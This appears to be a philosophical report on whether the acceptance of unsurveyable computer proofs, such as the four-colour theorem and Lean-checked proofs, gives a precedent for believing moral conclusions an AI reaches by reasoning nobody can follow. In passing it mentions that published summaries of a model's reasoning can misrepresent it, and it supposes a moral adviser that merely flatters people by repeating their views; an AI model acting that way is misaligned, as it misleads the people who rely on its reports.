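# Computer-Generated Proofs as a Precedent for Accepting Moral Conclusions Reached by AI

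## The question, the terms and the argument to be tested

A computer-generated proof is a mathematical proof that a computer produces, in whole or in part, usually because it takes more steps than a person could carry out. Mathematicians have argued about such proofs since 1976, when a computer checked the cases of the four-colour theorem, but they have largely come to accept them. The proofs have since grown much longer. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in a 17-million-line proof of that famous conjecture about the prime numbers. No human yet fully understands the proof, according to the mathematician James Maynard in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing Its $1 Million Prize* (2026).

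Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, described a phone app that gives verdicts on moral dilemmas the way a map app gives directions. Howell thinks there is something wrong with forming moral beliefs like this, even if moral truths exist and some people know them. He has no such worry about relying on a map app for directions.

Suppose one machine reports that a theorem is true and that its proof, which nobody can read, has passed every check. Another machine reports that eating farmed fish is wrong, but its reasoning is too long or too strange for anyone to follow. Mathematicians have mostly been willing to believe such theorems. Would it be reasonable to believe the moral conclusion?

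Many people would refuse to accept an AI's moral conclusions. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) reviews earlier research in which people seem reluctant to have an AI make moral decisions, partly because they want to be able to question whoever decided and hold someone responsible. But this reluctance is not fixed. In the experiment reported in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), which used 18 moral dilemmas, AI recommendations that came with reasons swayed participants about as much as human social pressure did, and recommendations without reasons swayed them less. These findings describe how people respond to AI moral judgments, and the comparison with mathematics might help settle whether those responses are rational.

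### Axioms, rules and formal proofs

An axiom is a statement that a proof takes as given. An inference rule lets us derive a new statement from earlier statements of a certain form. A proof, in the strict sense, is a list of statements, ending with the theorem, in which every line is either an axiom or comes from earlier lines by one of the rules.

Here is a very small one. Write S for "the number after", so that 1 is S0 and 2 is SS0. Take two axioms about addition:

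- Axiom A: x + 0 = x
- Axiom B: x + Sy = S(x + y)

Take two rules as well. One may put any number in place of a letter in an axiom, and one may swap equals for equals. Then:

1. S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0), from axiom B, with S0 for x and 0 for y.
2. S0 + 0 = S0, from axiom A, with S0 for x.
3. S0 + S0 = SS0, from lines 1 and 2, putting S0 in place of S0 + 0.

Line 3 is the statement that 1 + 1 = 2. Someone who had never heard of numbers could check this derivation line by line by comparing the shapes of the symbols, without understanding what they mean.

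A formal proof is written out so completely that every step can be checked mechanically in this way. Proofs in mathematical journals leave out whatever a trained reader can fill in. Putting it all back makes them enormously longer, which is why people generally leave the checking to software, as Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. A proof assistant is a program in which people (and now AI systems) write formal proofs and have them checked. Rocq, Isabelle and HOL Light are well-known examples. Lean, which Taylor (2026) describes in *Lean for the working mathematician* as both a programming language and a proof assistant, is the most popular among mathematicians. A small piece of code inside the program, the kernel, accepts or rejects each step, applying to 17 million lines the same kind of check that a person could apply by hand to the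 three lines above.

Until recently people had to write formal proofs by hand. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and has some 500,000 lines. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in September 2026, has 13 million lines, which its AI generated in 11 days. For this report that is a change in kind, because a person who writes out a formal proof has at least been through it, and when an AI writes one, it may be that nobody has.

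Two further points about these terms will matter when the comparison turns to ethics.

A statement is distinct from its proof, and the proof establishes only what the statement says. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean accepts as a well-formed statement, though it is false because Lean counts 0 among the natural numbers and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This version would do no harm, since nobody could prove it, but it shows that a formal statement can fail to say what people take it to say. A statement is faithful if it says what people mean by the theorem.

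The other concerns what makes axioms acceptable. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, recounts the dispute over this between Gottlob Frege and David Hilbert. Frege held that axioms express thoughts about a definite subject matter, and that proving them consistent could not establish that the things they describe exist. Hilbert emphasized the formal relations that axioms lay down, and held that their consistency gives grounds for accepting a theory. Working mathematicians can usually ignore this dispute, but it is harder to ignore in ethics, where a consistent set of principles can still be monstrous.

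### Believing, knowing and understanding why

To believe a claim is to take it to be true. Knowing it also requires that the claim be true and that the belief have the right sort of support, so a lucky guess does not count. Philosophers disagree about what the right sort of support is, but almost all of them allow that it can come from testimony, that is, from being told by another source. For example, a student who reads in a good textbook that the square root of 2 is not a fraction knows that it is not.

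A student who has only read that the square root of 2 is irrational may have no idea why. To understand why a claim is true is to grasp the reasons that make it true, and Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, describes this grasp as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why can follow another person's explanation and give one in her own words. She can draw the conclusion from the reason and identify the right reason for the conclusion, and she can do both in new, similar cases. Unlike the student who has only read the result, a student who understands the proof can adapt it to the square root of 3 and see where it fails for the square root of 4, which is 2.

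Hills offers this as an account of moral understanding in particular. She thinks people usually cannot acquire such understanding through testimony, because abilities come with practice. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* disputes where she draws the boundary between knowing and understanding in ethics. It defends the view that moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong, and objects that Hills leaves no room for what first-hand experience contributes to it.

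Examples of the gap between them are at least easy to find in mathematics. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge, who found the proof with an AI model, as saying that he was presenting "a complete argument before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics".

### Moral claims, pure and mixed

A moral claim is a claim that something is right or wrong, good or bad, fair or unfair, or that somebody owes something to somebody. "It is wrong to eat farmed fish" is a moral claim, while "Fish feel pain" is a factual claim that is relevant to it.

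Most moral claims that people argue about depend on empirical facts, which complicates the question of whether to accept an AI's moral conclusions. Suppose an AI tells a woman that eating fish is wrong, and the only relevant thing it knows that she doesn't is how a fish's nervous system works. If she takes its word, she is trusting it about biology. Howell calls this empirical moral deference. It isn't the kind of deference that bothers people, and he sees little wrong with it in general, though he allows that it might be irresponsible when the moral stakes are very high.

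The case that bothers people is pure moral deference. In *What's Wrong with Moral Deference?*, deference is pure when the person who defers already knows every relevant non-moral fact that the adviser knows. Suppose a woman has read all the biology but still cannot tell whether the pain of a fish outweighs the pleasure of her dinner. If she believes that it does only because an AI says so, her deference is pure.

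Howell further divides the pure cases into derivative and foundational deference. In derivative deference, an adviser works out what follows from values one already has. Howell imagines a woman who asks a priest whether to lie to her parents about how well they raised her. The priest tallies the points for and against like a calculator, using her own commitments. In foundational deference, one takes on a new value that does not follow from any value one already has. He finds the foundational cases the most troubling.

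In derivative deference, a person supplies the values and leaves someone else to work out at length what follows from them, roughly as a theorem is derived from axioms. In foundational deference, the adviser supplies the values too. Accepting an AI's moral conclusion could involve either kind of deference, reliance on disputed facts, or a mixture of these. If nobody can follow the AI's reasoning, reading it won't reveal which of these applies.

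### What depends on moral realism

The question matters most to moral realists, who think that moral claims can be true independently of what anyone believes or feels. If they are right, people have probably not discovered every moral truth, and a sufficiently good reasoner might find some that they have missed. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* quotes the philosopher Sarah McGrath, who argues that if there are deep and unobvious moral facts, some people should be better placed than others to discover them, and deferring to those people should seem no odder than deferring to a geographer. It does seem odder, which is awkward for realists, and some philosophers even treat it as evidence against realism.

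The question can still arise for someone who is not a realist. It may seem not to arise for an emotivist, who thinks that moral claims express feelings and report no facts, because a machine cannot be better informed than she is about a subject on which there is no information. But Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, objects that although emotivism gives an easy explanation of what is wrong with moral deference, it cannot account for moral disagreement. She also points out that more sophisticated non-realists make room for deference. Allan Gibbard, for example, holds that when conditions are right, another person's finding a norm credible counts in favour of accepting it oneself. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* also argues that the puzzle about deference arises for various non-realist views.

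Hills has a further reason for doubting that scepticism settles the matter. Someone who gave up on moral truth and on justified moral belief should presumably stop making moral judgments. But people who refuse to take moral claims on trust still make moral judgments, and they refuse because they think it important to make up their own minds.

The machine also has a use that does not depend on moral facts. Even an emotivist would want to know if two of her own commitments could not both be honoured, and if the proof were too long for her to follow, she would face the same question about whether to believe it.

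### The argument from computer proofs

The argument that the precedent suggests can now be stated.

1. People rationally accept some theorems whose proofs no human can follow.
2. Certain features of those cases make the acceptance rational.
3. Moral conclusions that an AI reaches by reasoning no human can follow could have the same features.
4. Nothing special to morality defeats the acceptance of a conclusion that has them.
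5. So people could rationally accept moral conclusions that an AI reaches by reasoning they cannot follow.

"Accept" here means believe, or at least believe firmly enough to build on. Howell separates deferring in belief from deferring in action, as when a man with no sense of style wears the shirt his wife recommends without forming any view about it. The argument primarily concerns belief. "Could" is meant weakly, so the conclusion can be true even if no AI system has yet produced a moral claim that anyone should accept on these terms.

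Premise 1 depends on the idea of surveyability. A proof is surveyable if a competent human can go through it and check it as a whole. The premise needs only one case of an unsurveyable proof that people are nonetheless rational to rely on. However, a proof that "no human can follow" may be unreadable only in its current form. Aryal compared formal proofs by OpenAI's systems with those in Mathlib, the main Lean library, which people built up over years. The AI-written proofs achieved 31% of the shortening available from proving each repeated piece once and reusing it, compared with 73% in Mathlib. Some of what makes machine proofs hard to read may therefore be repetition that somebody could later remove.

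Premise 2 depends on formal checking and on entitlement, the philosopher Tyler Burge's term for a warrant to believe something that does not require the believer to have or state reasons. Several features of formal checking might provide this entitlement: the kernel tests every step against fixed rules, people can read the statement even when they cannot read the proof, and separate programs can repeat the check. Whichever features matter, the argument needs them to be enough for rational acceptance wherever nothing counts against accepting the conclusion. If they were enough only in combination with something peculiar to mathematics, they could be present in ethics without supporting any moral conclusion.

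A longer list of features makes premise 2 safer, but it makes premise 3 harder to believe, because a moral conclusion would need to have every feature on the list. Anyone asked to grant both premises should check that the list is the same in each.

Premise 3 depends on checkability, meaning whether anything in ethics could check arguments as the kernel checks proofs in mathematics. It also depends on validity, the property an argument has when its conclusion follows from its premises, and on independence, since a second check adds little if it is prone to the same errors as the first. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) describes one obstacle to checking moral reasoning. Good moral reasoning can be hard to distinguish from rhetoric that merely justifies a verdict, and the summaries that AI companies publish in place of a model's reasoning can misrepresent that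 reasoning. A proof assistant has other limits, but it can check a derivation without having to judge whether it is sincere.

Premise 4 concerns moral deference, and depends on whether understanding why a conclusion is true matters more in ethics than elsewhere. A defeater here is a consideration that removes the support a belief would otherwise have. Philosophers disagree about whether morality supplies one. In *Skepticism about pure moral deference*, McGrath holds that a person who defers purely cannot do the right thing for the reasons that make it right. Sliwa thinks moral deference seems odd because of badly chosen examples, such as a man who has to phone a friend to find out whether he should ruin his suit to save a drowning child. According to McGrath, Williamson (2025) attributes the oddity to a parochial taste for autonomy. McGrath defends her explanation against both and applies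 it to cases in which the adviser is a machine.

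## Surveyability: the four-colour theorem and proofs too long to read

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries always differ. Neighbours must share a stretch of border, not just a point, and every country must be in one piece. Francis Guthrie raised the question in 1852, after noticing that he needed only four colours for the counties of England. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved the theorem in 1976 with the help of a computer, and nobody could check their whole proof by hand.

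### How the proof works

The proof starts by assuming that the theorem is false, so some maps need five colours. A map with the fewest countries among these is called minimal. Any map with fewer countries needs at most four colours. The aim is to show that no minimal map can exist.

Suppose the minimal map contains a country with exactly three neighbours. If that country is removed, the remaining map has fewer countries, so four colours are enough for it. When the country is put back, its neighbours use at most three colours, which leaves one for it, so the whole map needs only four colours after all. The minimal map therefore cannot contain a country with three neighbours.

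A configuration is an arrangement of one or more countries, and it is reducible if an argument of this kind shows that the minimal map cannot contain it. A country with four neighbours is also reducible, but the argument is longer because the neighbours may use all four colours. It then has to show that swapping colours elsewhere on the map always frees one of them.

A set of configurations is unavoidable if every map of the relevant sort contains at least one of them. Every such map has a country with two, three, four or five neighbours, so these four configurations form an unavoidable set. If all four were reducible, the minimal map would have to contain one of them but could not, and the theorem would follow. Alfred Kempe published a proof of this kind in 1879, but his argument for five neighbours was wrong. Appel and Haken kept his strategy and replaced the five-neighbour country with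 a long list of larger configurations.

To show that a set is unavoidable, they used a kind of bookkeeping, discharging, which Heinrich Heesch had invented. Give each country a charge equal to 6 minus the number of its neighbours. A country with five neighbours gets 1, a country with six gets 0, a country with seven gets −1, and so on. If every country has at least five neighbours, the charges always add up to 12. Now let every country with five neighbours give a fifth of a unit to each neighbour that has seven or more neighbours of its own. The total is still 12, so some country must still have a positive charge. There are only a few places where it could be:

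- A country with five neighbours starts with 1, and keeps some of it only if it touches a country with five or six neighbours.
- A country with six neighbours starts with 0 and receives nothing.
- A country with seven neighbours starts with −1, so it ends up positive only if at least six of its neighbours have five neighbours each. Two of those six must then touch each other.
- A country with eight neighbours starts with −2 and receives at most 8/5. Larger countries fall even further short.

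So every map of this sort contains either two touching countries with five neighbours each, or a country with five neighbours touching one with six. A reader can check this in a few minutes. But neither configuration is reducible, so Appel and Haken needed a much more elaborate way of moving the charge.

Testing a larger configuration for reducibility means checking the colourings of the ring of countries around it. *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* (Wilson, 2016) gives the example of the Birkhoff diamond, a cluster of four countries with five neighbours each, which has a ring of six. That ring can be coloured in 31 essentially different ways. Sixteen of these extend directly to the diamond, and the other 15 do so after some colours are swapped. The diamond is therefore reducible, and a patient person could check this by hand. But the number of colourings roughly triples with each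 country added to the ring, and a ring of 14 has 199,291 of them.

Appel and Haken built the final unavoidable set by hand, using 487 rules for moving charge and examining about 10,000 places where positive charge could end up. Computers tested the 1,482 configurations in the published set, which had rings of up to 14 countries, and found every one reducible. The project took 1,200 hours on three machines. Wilson reports Appel and Haken's estimate that a person working 40 hours a week would need about five years to check the computer's output for just one of the harder configurations.

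Appel and Haken thought somebody could check the discharging part by hand in a couple of months. The journal's referees did check it from the full notes, and they checked the reducibility part by running an independent program.

### How mathematicians received it

Haken presented the proof to a packed lecture hall in Toronto in the summer of 1976. One witness expected a great ovation but heard polite applause. Many of the mathematicians were uneasy and suggested that there might be an error in the hundreds of pages of printout. Later a head of department refused to let Appel and Haken meet his graduate students. He feared that no first-rate mathematician would now look for a decent proof, because someone else already had the credit for being first.

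According to Secco and Pereira's *Proofs Versus Experiments* (2017), Appel remembered hearing that the audience at an early talk in Berkeley had split by age. People over forty could not believe that a proof by computer was correct, while people under forty could not believe that a proof with 700 pages of hand calculation was correct.

The younger group had a point. When Appel's daughter Laurel went through the 700 pages, she found about 800 mistakes, most of them typos. A team that re-proved the theorem in the 1990s was also more worried about the hand-checked part than about the computer. But such mistakes did little damage. Lipton (2009) recalls in *The Four Color Theorem* that Haken told him he could easily replace any configuration that turned out not to be reducible. The one notable error that emerged after publication took Haken two weeks to correct.

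Other critics complained that they had learned too little from the proof. The mathematician Ian Stewart said the result looked like "a kind of monstrous coincidence", because the proof did not explain why an unavoidable set of reducible configurations exists. In a 1990 article that Cook summarizes on his website, Paul Halmos accepted that the proof establishes the theorem but did not think it a good proof, because it gives so little insight into its subject.

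### Tymoczko's argument

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that anyone who accepts the four-colour theorem has to give up some traditional beliefs about mathematics. Womack (1993), in *The Crucial Role of Proof*, and Secco and Pereira both reconstruct his argument, which goes roughly as follows.

1. Proofs are convincing, surveyable and formalizable (that is, one could turn them into formal proofs).
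2. Appel and Haken's proof is convincing and formalizable, but it is not surveyable, because no mathematician could go through the reducibility calculations in a lifetime.
3. Mathematicians accept those calculations because they trust computers, and this trust rests on empirical evidence about machines and programs.
4. So either Appel and Haken have not given a proof, or the concept of proof has changed and mathematics now has an empirical element.

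Tymoczko thought that Appel and Haken had proved the four-colour theorem, so he concluded that the concept of proof had changed. Philosophers traditionally held that people know theorems a priori, or independently of experience, and with a certainty that natural science cannot match. Tymoczko thought the four-colour theorem was the first theorem that people know only a posteriori, through experience.

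There is a tension in Premise 1, since formal proofs are usually far too long to survey. This ordinarily does no harm, because a mathematician can go through a short informal proof and be satisfied that a formal one exists. In 1979, however, the only reason to think that the four-colour theorem had a formal proof was the output of a computer program. Georges Gonthier has since used the proof assistant Coq to check a complete formal proof, but anyone who relies on that check is still relying on a computer.

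Tymoczko illustrated his view by describing a community of mathematicians on Mars. One of them, Simon, is a genius. He proves many theorems that others have also proved, and some that nobody else can prove. When a step would take too long to write out, he notes that he has verified it. His colleagues can sometimes reconstruct the missing proof, but not always. Because he is so good, they come to accept his word, and they justify steps in their own papers by writing "Simon says".

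Tymoczko thought that writing "by computer" is a similar move. If mathematicians on Earth are entitled to make it and the Martians are not, the reason is better evidence that computers are reliable, and this evidence cannot be a surveyable proof.

He also asked what would happen if a supercomputer reported a proof, too long for anyone to follow, that the standard axioms of arithmetic contradict each other. He doubted that mathematicians would know what to do. Womack replies that they would be extremely sceptical of a traditional proof of the same thing, so the example shows only how reluctant people are to give up arithmetic. That seems right, but the example also suggests that the four-colour theorem was an easy case. By 1968 mathematicians had proved it for every map with up to 40 countries, so accepting the computer's proof did not require anybody to give up a deeply held belief.

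### Replies to Tymoczko

Paul Teller rejected premise 1. He held that surveyability lets people check that a proof is correct but is not part of what makes it a proof. The means of checking have grown over time to include pencil and paper, log tables, calculators and now computers, so whether a proof is surveyable depends on who is reading it and with what tools. A proof that a beginner cannot follow is still a proof in the ordinary sense, and so is one that no mathematician can follow, if the computer that produced it used the same methods that mathematicians use.

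Teller seems to be right about the word "proof", but this does not help Simon's colleagues decide whether to believe him. Teller grants that people may legitimately worry whether an unsurveyable proof is correct, and the argument from computer proofs concerns that worry. His distinction also applies to ethics. A moral argument could be good even if nobody could follow it, but people would still need some reason to think it was good.

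Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that the proof rests on empirical evidence, but denied that this was new. Their example is the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100. Write 1 to 50 in one row and 100 down to 51 beneath it, and each of the 50 columns adds up to 101, so the total is 5,050. Tymoczko regarded this as a model of a proof that contains everything a reader needs in order to be convinced. Detlefsen and Luker pointed out that the reader must also believe four other things:

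- The method is mathematically sound.
- The instructions carry out that method correctly.
- Whoever or whatever does the calculating follows the instructions.
- The reported result is the one that actually came out.

All four apply to a person working by hand as much as to a computer. Mathematicians can also miss errors when they check each other's proofs. Womack retells how two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, announced contradictory results, exchanged proofs, and could not find a mistake in each other's work. The Japanese group withdrew to reconsider only after a third group had sided with the Americans.

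Detlefsen and Luker are probably right on this point against Tymoczko. He conceded that ordinary proofs also depend on empirical factors, and claimed only that computers do not offer the same guarantees. Womack replies that more things can go wrong with a computer, but that this is a difference of degree. However, Detlefsen and Luker's list is more useful than their conclusion, because the items on it are easier to establish in some cases than in others. Anyone can see that pairing the numbers is a sound way to add them up. Appel and Haken gave an argument that their method is sound, and a person can follow it, but Simon's colleagues don't know what his method is.

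Krakowski (1980), in *The four color problem reconsidered*, denied premise 2. On Womack's account, he held that the computer had surveyed the calculations by going through them step by step. Tymoczko answered that admitting computers to the American Mathematical Society would not solve the problem. Krakowski's reply works just as well for Simon, who has also gone through every step of his proofs, if he is telling the truth, but his colleagues still need grounds for believing them.

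Stuart Shanker went further than Tymoczko. Drawing on Wittgenstein, he agreed that a proof must be surveyable and concluded that Appel and Haken had not proved a theorem but had solved the problem empirically, by something like an experiment. Wittgenstein drew a sharp line between proofs and experiments. If an experiment comes out differently the second time, that may be a discovery, but if a calculation does, somebody has made a mistake, because the result is part of what makes it the same calculation.

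Secco and Pereira use this contrast to reach the opposite verdict. They think Tymoczko used "survey" in two senses, which they separate using a distinction from the philosopher O. Bradley Bassler. A proof is locally surveyable if one can check each of its steps, and globally surveyable if one can grasp why steps of that kind are enough to prove the theorem. Humans cannot survey the reducibility calculations locally, but they can survey the proof globally, because Appel and Haken described the procedures that the computer followed. These descriptions are also instructions that anyone could start carrying out by hand, although nobody would live long enough to finish. On this reading, the computer was calculating, and a different result on another machine would have meant that one of the machines had made an error.

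This is more convincing than Shanker's view, which gives too much weight to who does the calculating. Margarita Levin imagined the population of China doing the sums for a proof by hand. No single person could survey the result, but it would be odd to say that the country had performed an experiment.

### What Simon's colleagues lack

Edward Swart, a mathematician who was working on the problem when Appel and Haken solved it, divided proofs by cases into three parts. One shows that the theorem is true if every case on some list has a certain property. Another shows that the list is complete. The third confirms that each case has the property, which may be easy enough to do in one's head or so laborious that it takes a computer.

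People can follow every part of the four-colour proof except the computer's checking of the configurations. They know what the computer had to do to each configuration and why the theorem follows if the checks were done correctly. People can repeat the checks too. Appel called the proof "easily replicable" because it repeatedly uses a few simple algorithms that an interested reader could program without overwhelming effort.

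Simon's colleagues have none of this. They do not know what his cases are, or whether he has any. Womack similarly says that we know how computers work but have no idea how Simon does. His colleagues have only his record. If he has been right hundreds of times, it would be strange to give his word no weight. But they have managed to check him only on theorems with proofs short enough for them to find, so his record is little evidence of how reliable he is on the longest proofs, where they need him.

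This kind of trust has gone wrong in the history of the four-colour problem. Heesch could often tell by looking at a configuration whether it was reducible, and Wilson puts his accuracy at 80 per cent or better. In 1971 Yoshio Shimamoto, who ran the computer centre at Brookhaven National Laboratory, found that the whole theorem would follow if one particular configuration was reducible in the required way. Heesch recognized it as one he had already listed as reducible. Shimamoto asked for another check anyway, and rumours of a solution began to spread around the world. After 26 hours of computing, the check showed that Heesch had been wrong to list the configuration as reducible.

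Shimamoto could settle the matter because there was a definite procedure for testing what Heesch had told him. The argument from computer proofs should therefore treat acceptance as rational partly because people know what task the machine carried out and why the conclusion follows if it succeeded. People also know this about a proof that passes a proof assistant's kernel, even if nobody knows how an AI found it.

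### A moral Simon

Suppose now that Simon's subject is ethics. He tells his colleagues which actions are wrong. They already agree with most of his verdicts, and occasionally one of them works out the reasons behind a surprising verdict and comes to accept it. In the remaining cases, he says the argument is too long to explain but that he has verified it. Eventually people begin to write "Simon says" in their own moral arguments.

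These people know no more about Simon's method than the mathematicians did, and they have a weaker record to go on. Reconstructing one of Simon's proofs settles whether he was right. In ethics, people can check Simon's verdicts only against their own moral judgments, so he will seem most reliable when he tells them what they already think, even if he is only flattering them. His record could still provide some evidence, because people do sometimes reject a moral claim, later discover good reasons for it and conclude that they had been mistaken. If this kept happening with Simon's verdicts, it would be a reason to take the next one seriously, though a much weaker reason than Shimamoto had.

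Suppose a hospital committee has written rules for deciding who gets a ventilator when there are too few. The members believe that fair rules would never move a patient down the list because of a disability alone. A computer checks all several million combinations of the characteristics that the rules mention and finds no case in which this happens. The members cannot repeat the work by hand, but they can read the rules, see why checking every combination is enough, and ask someone else to write a second program. If they conclude that their rules pass this test of fairness, they are trusting the computer in the same way that mathematicians trust it about the four-colour theorem.

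The committee itself supplied the standard of fairness, so this is close to what Howell calls derivative deference. When Simon says that eating farmed fish is wrong, he has presumably weighed the suffering of the fish against the interests of the people who eat them. He has no list of cases to show anybody, and his colleagues could not say what it would mean for a case to pass.

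## Entitlement: believing a computer without reasons of one's own

Mathematicians know what Appel and Haken's computer had to do, but nobody has followed every step it took. Tymoczko thought they believe its output because they have evidence that computers are reliable. The philosopher Tyler Burge disagreed, arguing that Appel and Haken needed no such evidence as long as nothing suggested that the machine had gone wrong. If Burge is right, it is easier to believe a computer rationally than Tymoczko supposed, and perhaps easier to believe an AI rationally about ethics.

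### Justification and entitlement

Burge uses "warrant" for whatever gives a person the right to hold a belief, and he distinguishes two kinds. One is justification, which a person has when she has reasons for the belief, for example because she has worked through a proof. The other is entitlement, which requires no reasons. A person can be entitled to a belief without understanding the warrant or even being able to think about it. A four-year-old who sees a dog in the garden is entitled to believe it is there, although she could not argue that her eyes are reliable.

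Her entitlement still depends on certain facts, though she does not have to know them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, her perception must be working properly, it must be reliable in the kind of environment that shaped it, and it must produce her belief in the normal way.

Burge thinks that people are also entitled to believe one another. Under his Acceptance Principle, which he published in 1993, a person may accept whatever someone presents to her as true, if she can understand it and has no stronger reasons against accepting it. His argument for the principle has three steps:

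1. Intelligible speech or writing is a sign of thought.
2. Thought is a sign of a rational source.
3. People can rely on rational sources to present the truth, other things being equal.

Burge thought that reflection on reason and communication was enough to establish the principle, with no need to count how often people tell the truth. People do not have to go through this reasoning before believing a friend. They simply believe what others tell them, and the principle describes their right to do so.

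A person can be entitled to believe something without knowing it. *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori* (Graham, 2018) gives an example in which Sally works out that 65,537 is prime and tells Rick. Rick gets a warrant of his own by understanding and accepting what she said. Sally's calculation also supports his belief, though he has never seen it. If she had only been guessing, Rick would still have his own warrant, but he would not know that the number is prime.

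Burge at first thought that someone in the chain of sources must know the claim. He later allowed that people can learn something from a chain in which nobody knows it, if the chain is a good route to the truth. Applying his view to computer proofs requires some such allowance, because nobody knew the four-colour theorem before the computer had finished.

### How belief in the four-colour theorem could be a priori

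Burge extended his account to computer proofs in 1998. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, begin their explanation of his argument with memory. A mathematician in the middle of a long proof wonders whether she has already proved a lemma, a minor result that she needs. She remembers that she has, and carries on. She relies on the proof she remembers, without reasoning that her memory is usually right and that the lemma is therefore probably true. If she had to add premises about her memory, every long proof would rest on empirical claims about its author.

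Burge calls memory a rational resource. A thermometer is only an empirical resource, because anyone who trusts it is doing more than reasoning. He holds that "resources for rationality are, other things equal, to be believed", and he counts Appel and Haken's computer as one of them. His argument can be set out like this:

1. The computer tested each configuration in the way that Appel and Haken would have done, only faster. They understood the procedure so well that they could in principle have said at any moment which configuration it had reached and how far the test had gone.
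2. The computer was therefore doing their reasoning for them.
3. People have an a priori entitlement to rely on whatever does their reasoning for them, unless they have grounds for thinking that it has gone wrong.
4. Appel and Haken had no such grounds, so they were entitled a priori to believe that every configuration was reducible.
5. The rest of the proof is ordinary mathematics, so they knew the whole theorem a priori.

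Duede and Davey describe the computer as checking whether 1,834 graphs were four-colourable. It actually tested configurations for reducibility, but the difference doesn't affect their argument.

On Burge's view, nobody needs Tymoczko's premise that computers are reliable, just as nobody needs a premise about memory. Burge accepts that an a priori belief can be wrong. If engineers had found a faulty circuit, Appel and Haken would have lost their warrant through an empirical discovery. But a belief can be open to empirical refutation without ever having had empirical support.

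Most people who believe the four-colour theorem have never looked at the program, and have only read or heard about the theorem from others. In 1993 Burge thought that a priori knowledge could also be passed on in this way. Begby's review of Burge's book *Cognition through Understanding* quotes Burge's example of the Pythagorean theorem, which most people first learn from someone else without knowing the proof. Burge held that they know it a priori if their source does. It would follow that millions of people know the four-colour theorem a priori, although nobody has read the whole proof.

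Burge came to think this went too far. He now accepts that a listener's warrant depends partly on the fact that somebody made the assertion, which she can find out only through her senses. All testimony therefore has some empirical support, though sometimes not much. The change seems to affect the computer case too, since Appel and Haken had to look at a printout. But Burge still holds that people are entitled to believe what others tell them without having reasons.

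The argument from computer proofs can still work if people's warrant for believing a theorem is partly empirical, because their belief can be rational anyway. It would be more worrying if believing computers were rational only because of long experience with them, since nobody has comparable experience of machines being right about ethics.

### Objections to Burge

Burge compared hearing a sentence with looking at a diagram in geometry. The diagram may help a student grasp a theorem, but it is not part of her grounds for believing it. Christensen and Kornblith (1997), in *Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori*, test this comparison by asking what happens if the experience was a hallucination. A student who learns that she hallucinated the diagram still has her grounds for the theorem. But suppose Ben believes there is a stop sign on the corner because Mary told him so. If he learns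 that he hallucinated the conversation, he loses his justification, so hearing Mary must have been part of it. Computer printouts seem to be like Mary's testimony. A mathematician who had only hallucinated the printout would have no grounds for thinking the configurations reducible.

Malmgren (2006), in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?*, criticizes Burge's reasons for thinking that perception doesn't help justify beliefs based on testimony. On her reading, Burge thinks that perception can support a belief in only two ways. Either the person can consciously trace the steps from the perception to the belief, or the perception has the right kind of content, as when seeing an apple supports a belief about the apple. He thinks that hearing words meets neither condition. Malmgren replies that in many uncontroversial cases perception supports a belief without meeting either one.

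Malmgren does not think her objection extends to memory, but Christensen and Kornblith have doubts about memory too. In their example, Sophie and Sam both remember that the Vikings reached America before Columbus, and both have forgotten how they learned it. Each has kept the memory only because it fits with their other beliefs about Vikings, which Sophie got from an excellent course and Sam got from a crackpot's book. Christensen and Kornblith think that Sophie's belief is justified and Sam's is not, so memory does more than store a conclusion. If they are right, even a proof worked out by hand over several days may rest partly on experience. This counts against Burge's claim that computer proofs are a priori, but it leaves them in much the same position as other long proofs.

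Appel and Haken also had to test their program. Duede and Davey accept that the tests were necessary, but only to establish that the machine was carrying out the mathematicians' reasoning. Once Appel and Haken were confident of this, the reasoning itself was their ground for believing the theorem.

This is hard to accept in full. Suppose two mathematicians run the same program on identical machines. One has tested hers for months, while the other bought hers an hour ago and has not tested it. Neither has reason to think her machine is faulty, but the first surely has a better right to believe the output. Burge could reply that both have the same entitlement and that the first also has some empirical warrant, since he allows a belief to have both kinds of support. That seems fair, but it suggests that the entitlement alone may be fairly weak and that much of people's confidence in computers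 comes from experience.

It is also unclear whether a computer is a rational source. Burge argues for the Acceptance Principle by inferring thought from words and reason from thought, but a computer in 1976 was not thinking when it printed a line of text. His account of computer proof avoids this problem because it treats the computer as an extension of Appel and Haken's reasoning. This works when people have written a program to follow their own procedure, but it helps less with a language model, which produces fluent text although nobody has decided what procedure it should follow.

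*The Ad Verecundiam Fallacy And Appeals To Expert Testimony* (2006) objects more generally that Burge's view does not adequately distinguish legitimate appeals to authority from fallacious ones. Burge can answer that people should stop believing a source when they have good reasons to distrust it. But someone who has never met a con man may have no such reasons, and the same is true of someone using an unfamiliar chatbot.

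### Arkoudas and Bringsjord: trusting only the checker

Konstantine Arkoudas and Selmer Bringsjord also think that people can know some computer-proved theorems a priori. They acknowledge a debt to Burge but find his 1993 view of testimony implausible on its face, and they argue differently. They distinguish searching for a proof from checking one. The search may use large amounts of complicated software written for the purpose, but if it produces a complete proof that a separate program can check, people have to trust only the checker, which is small, simple and always the same. Their main example is Gonthier's formal proof of the four-colour theorem.

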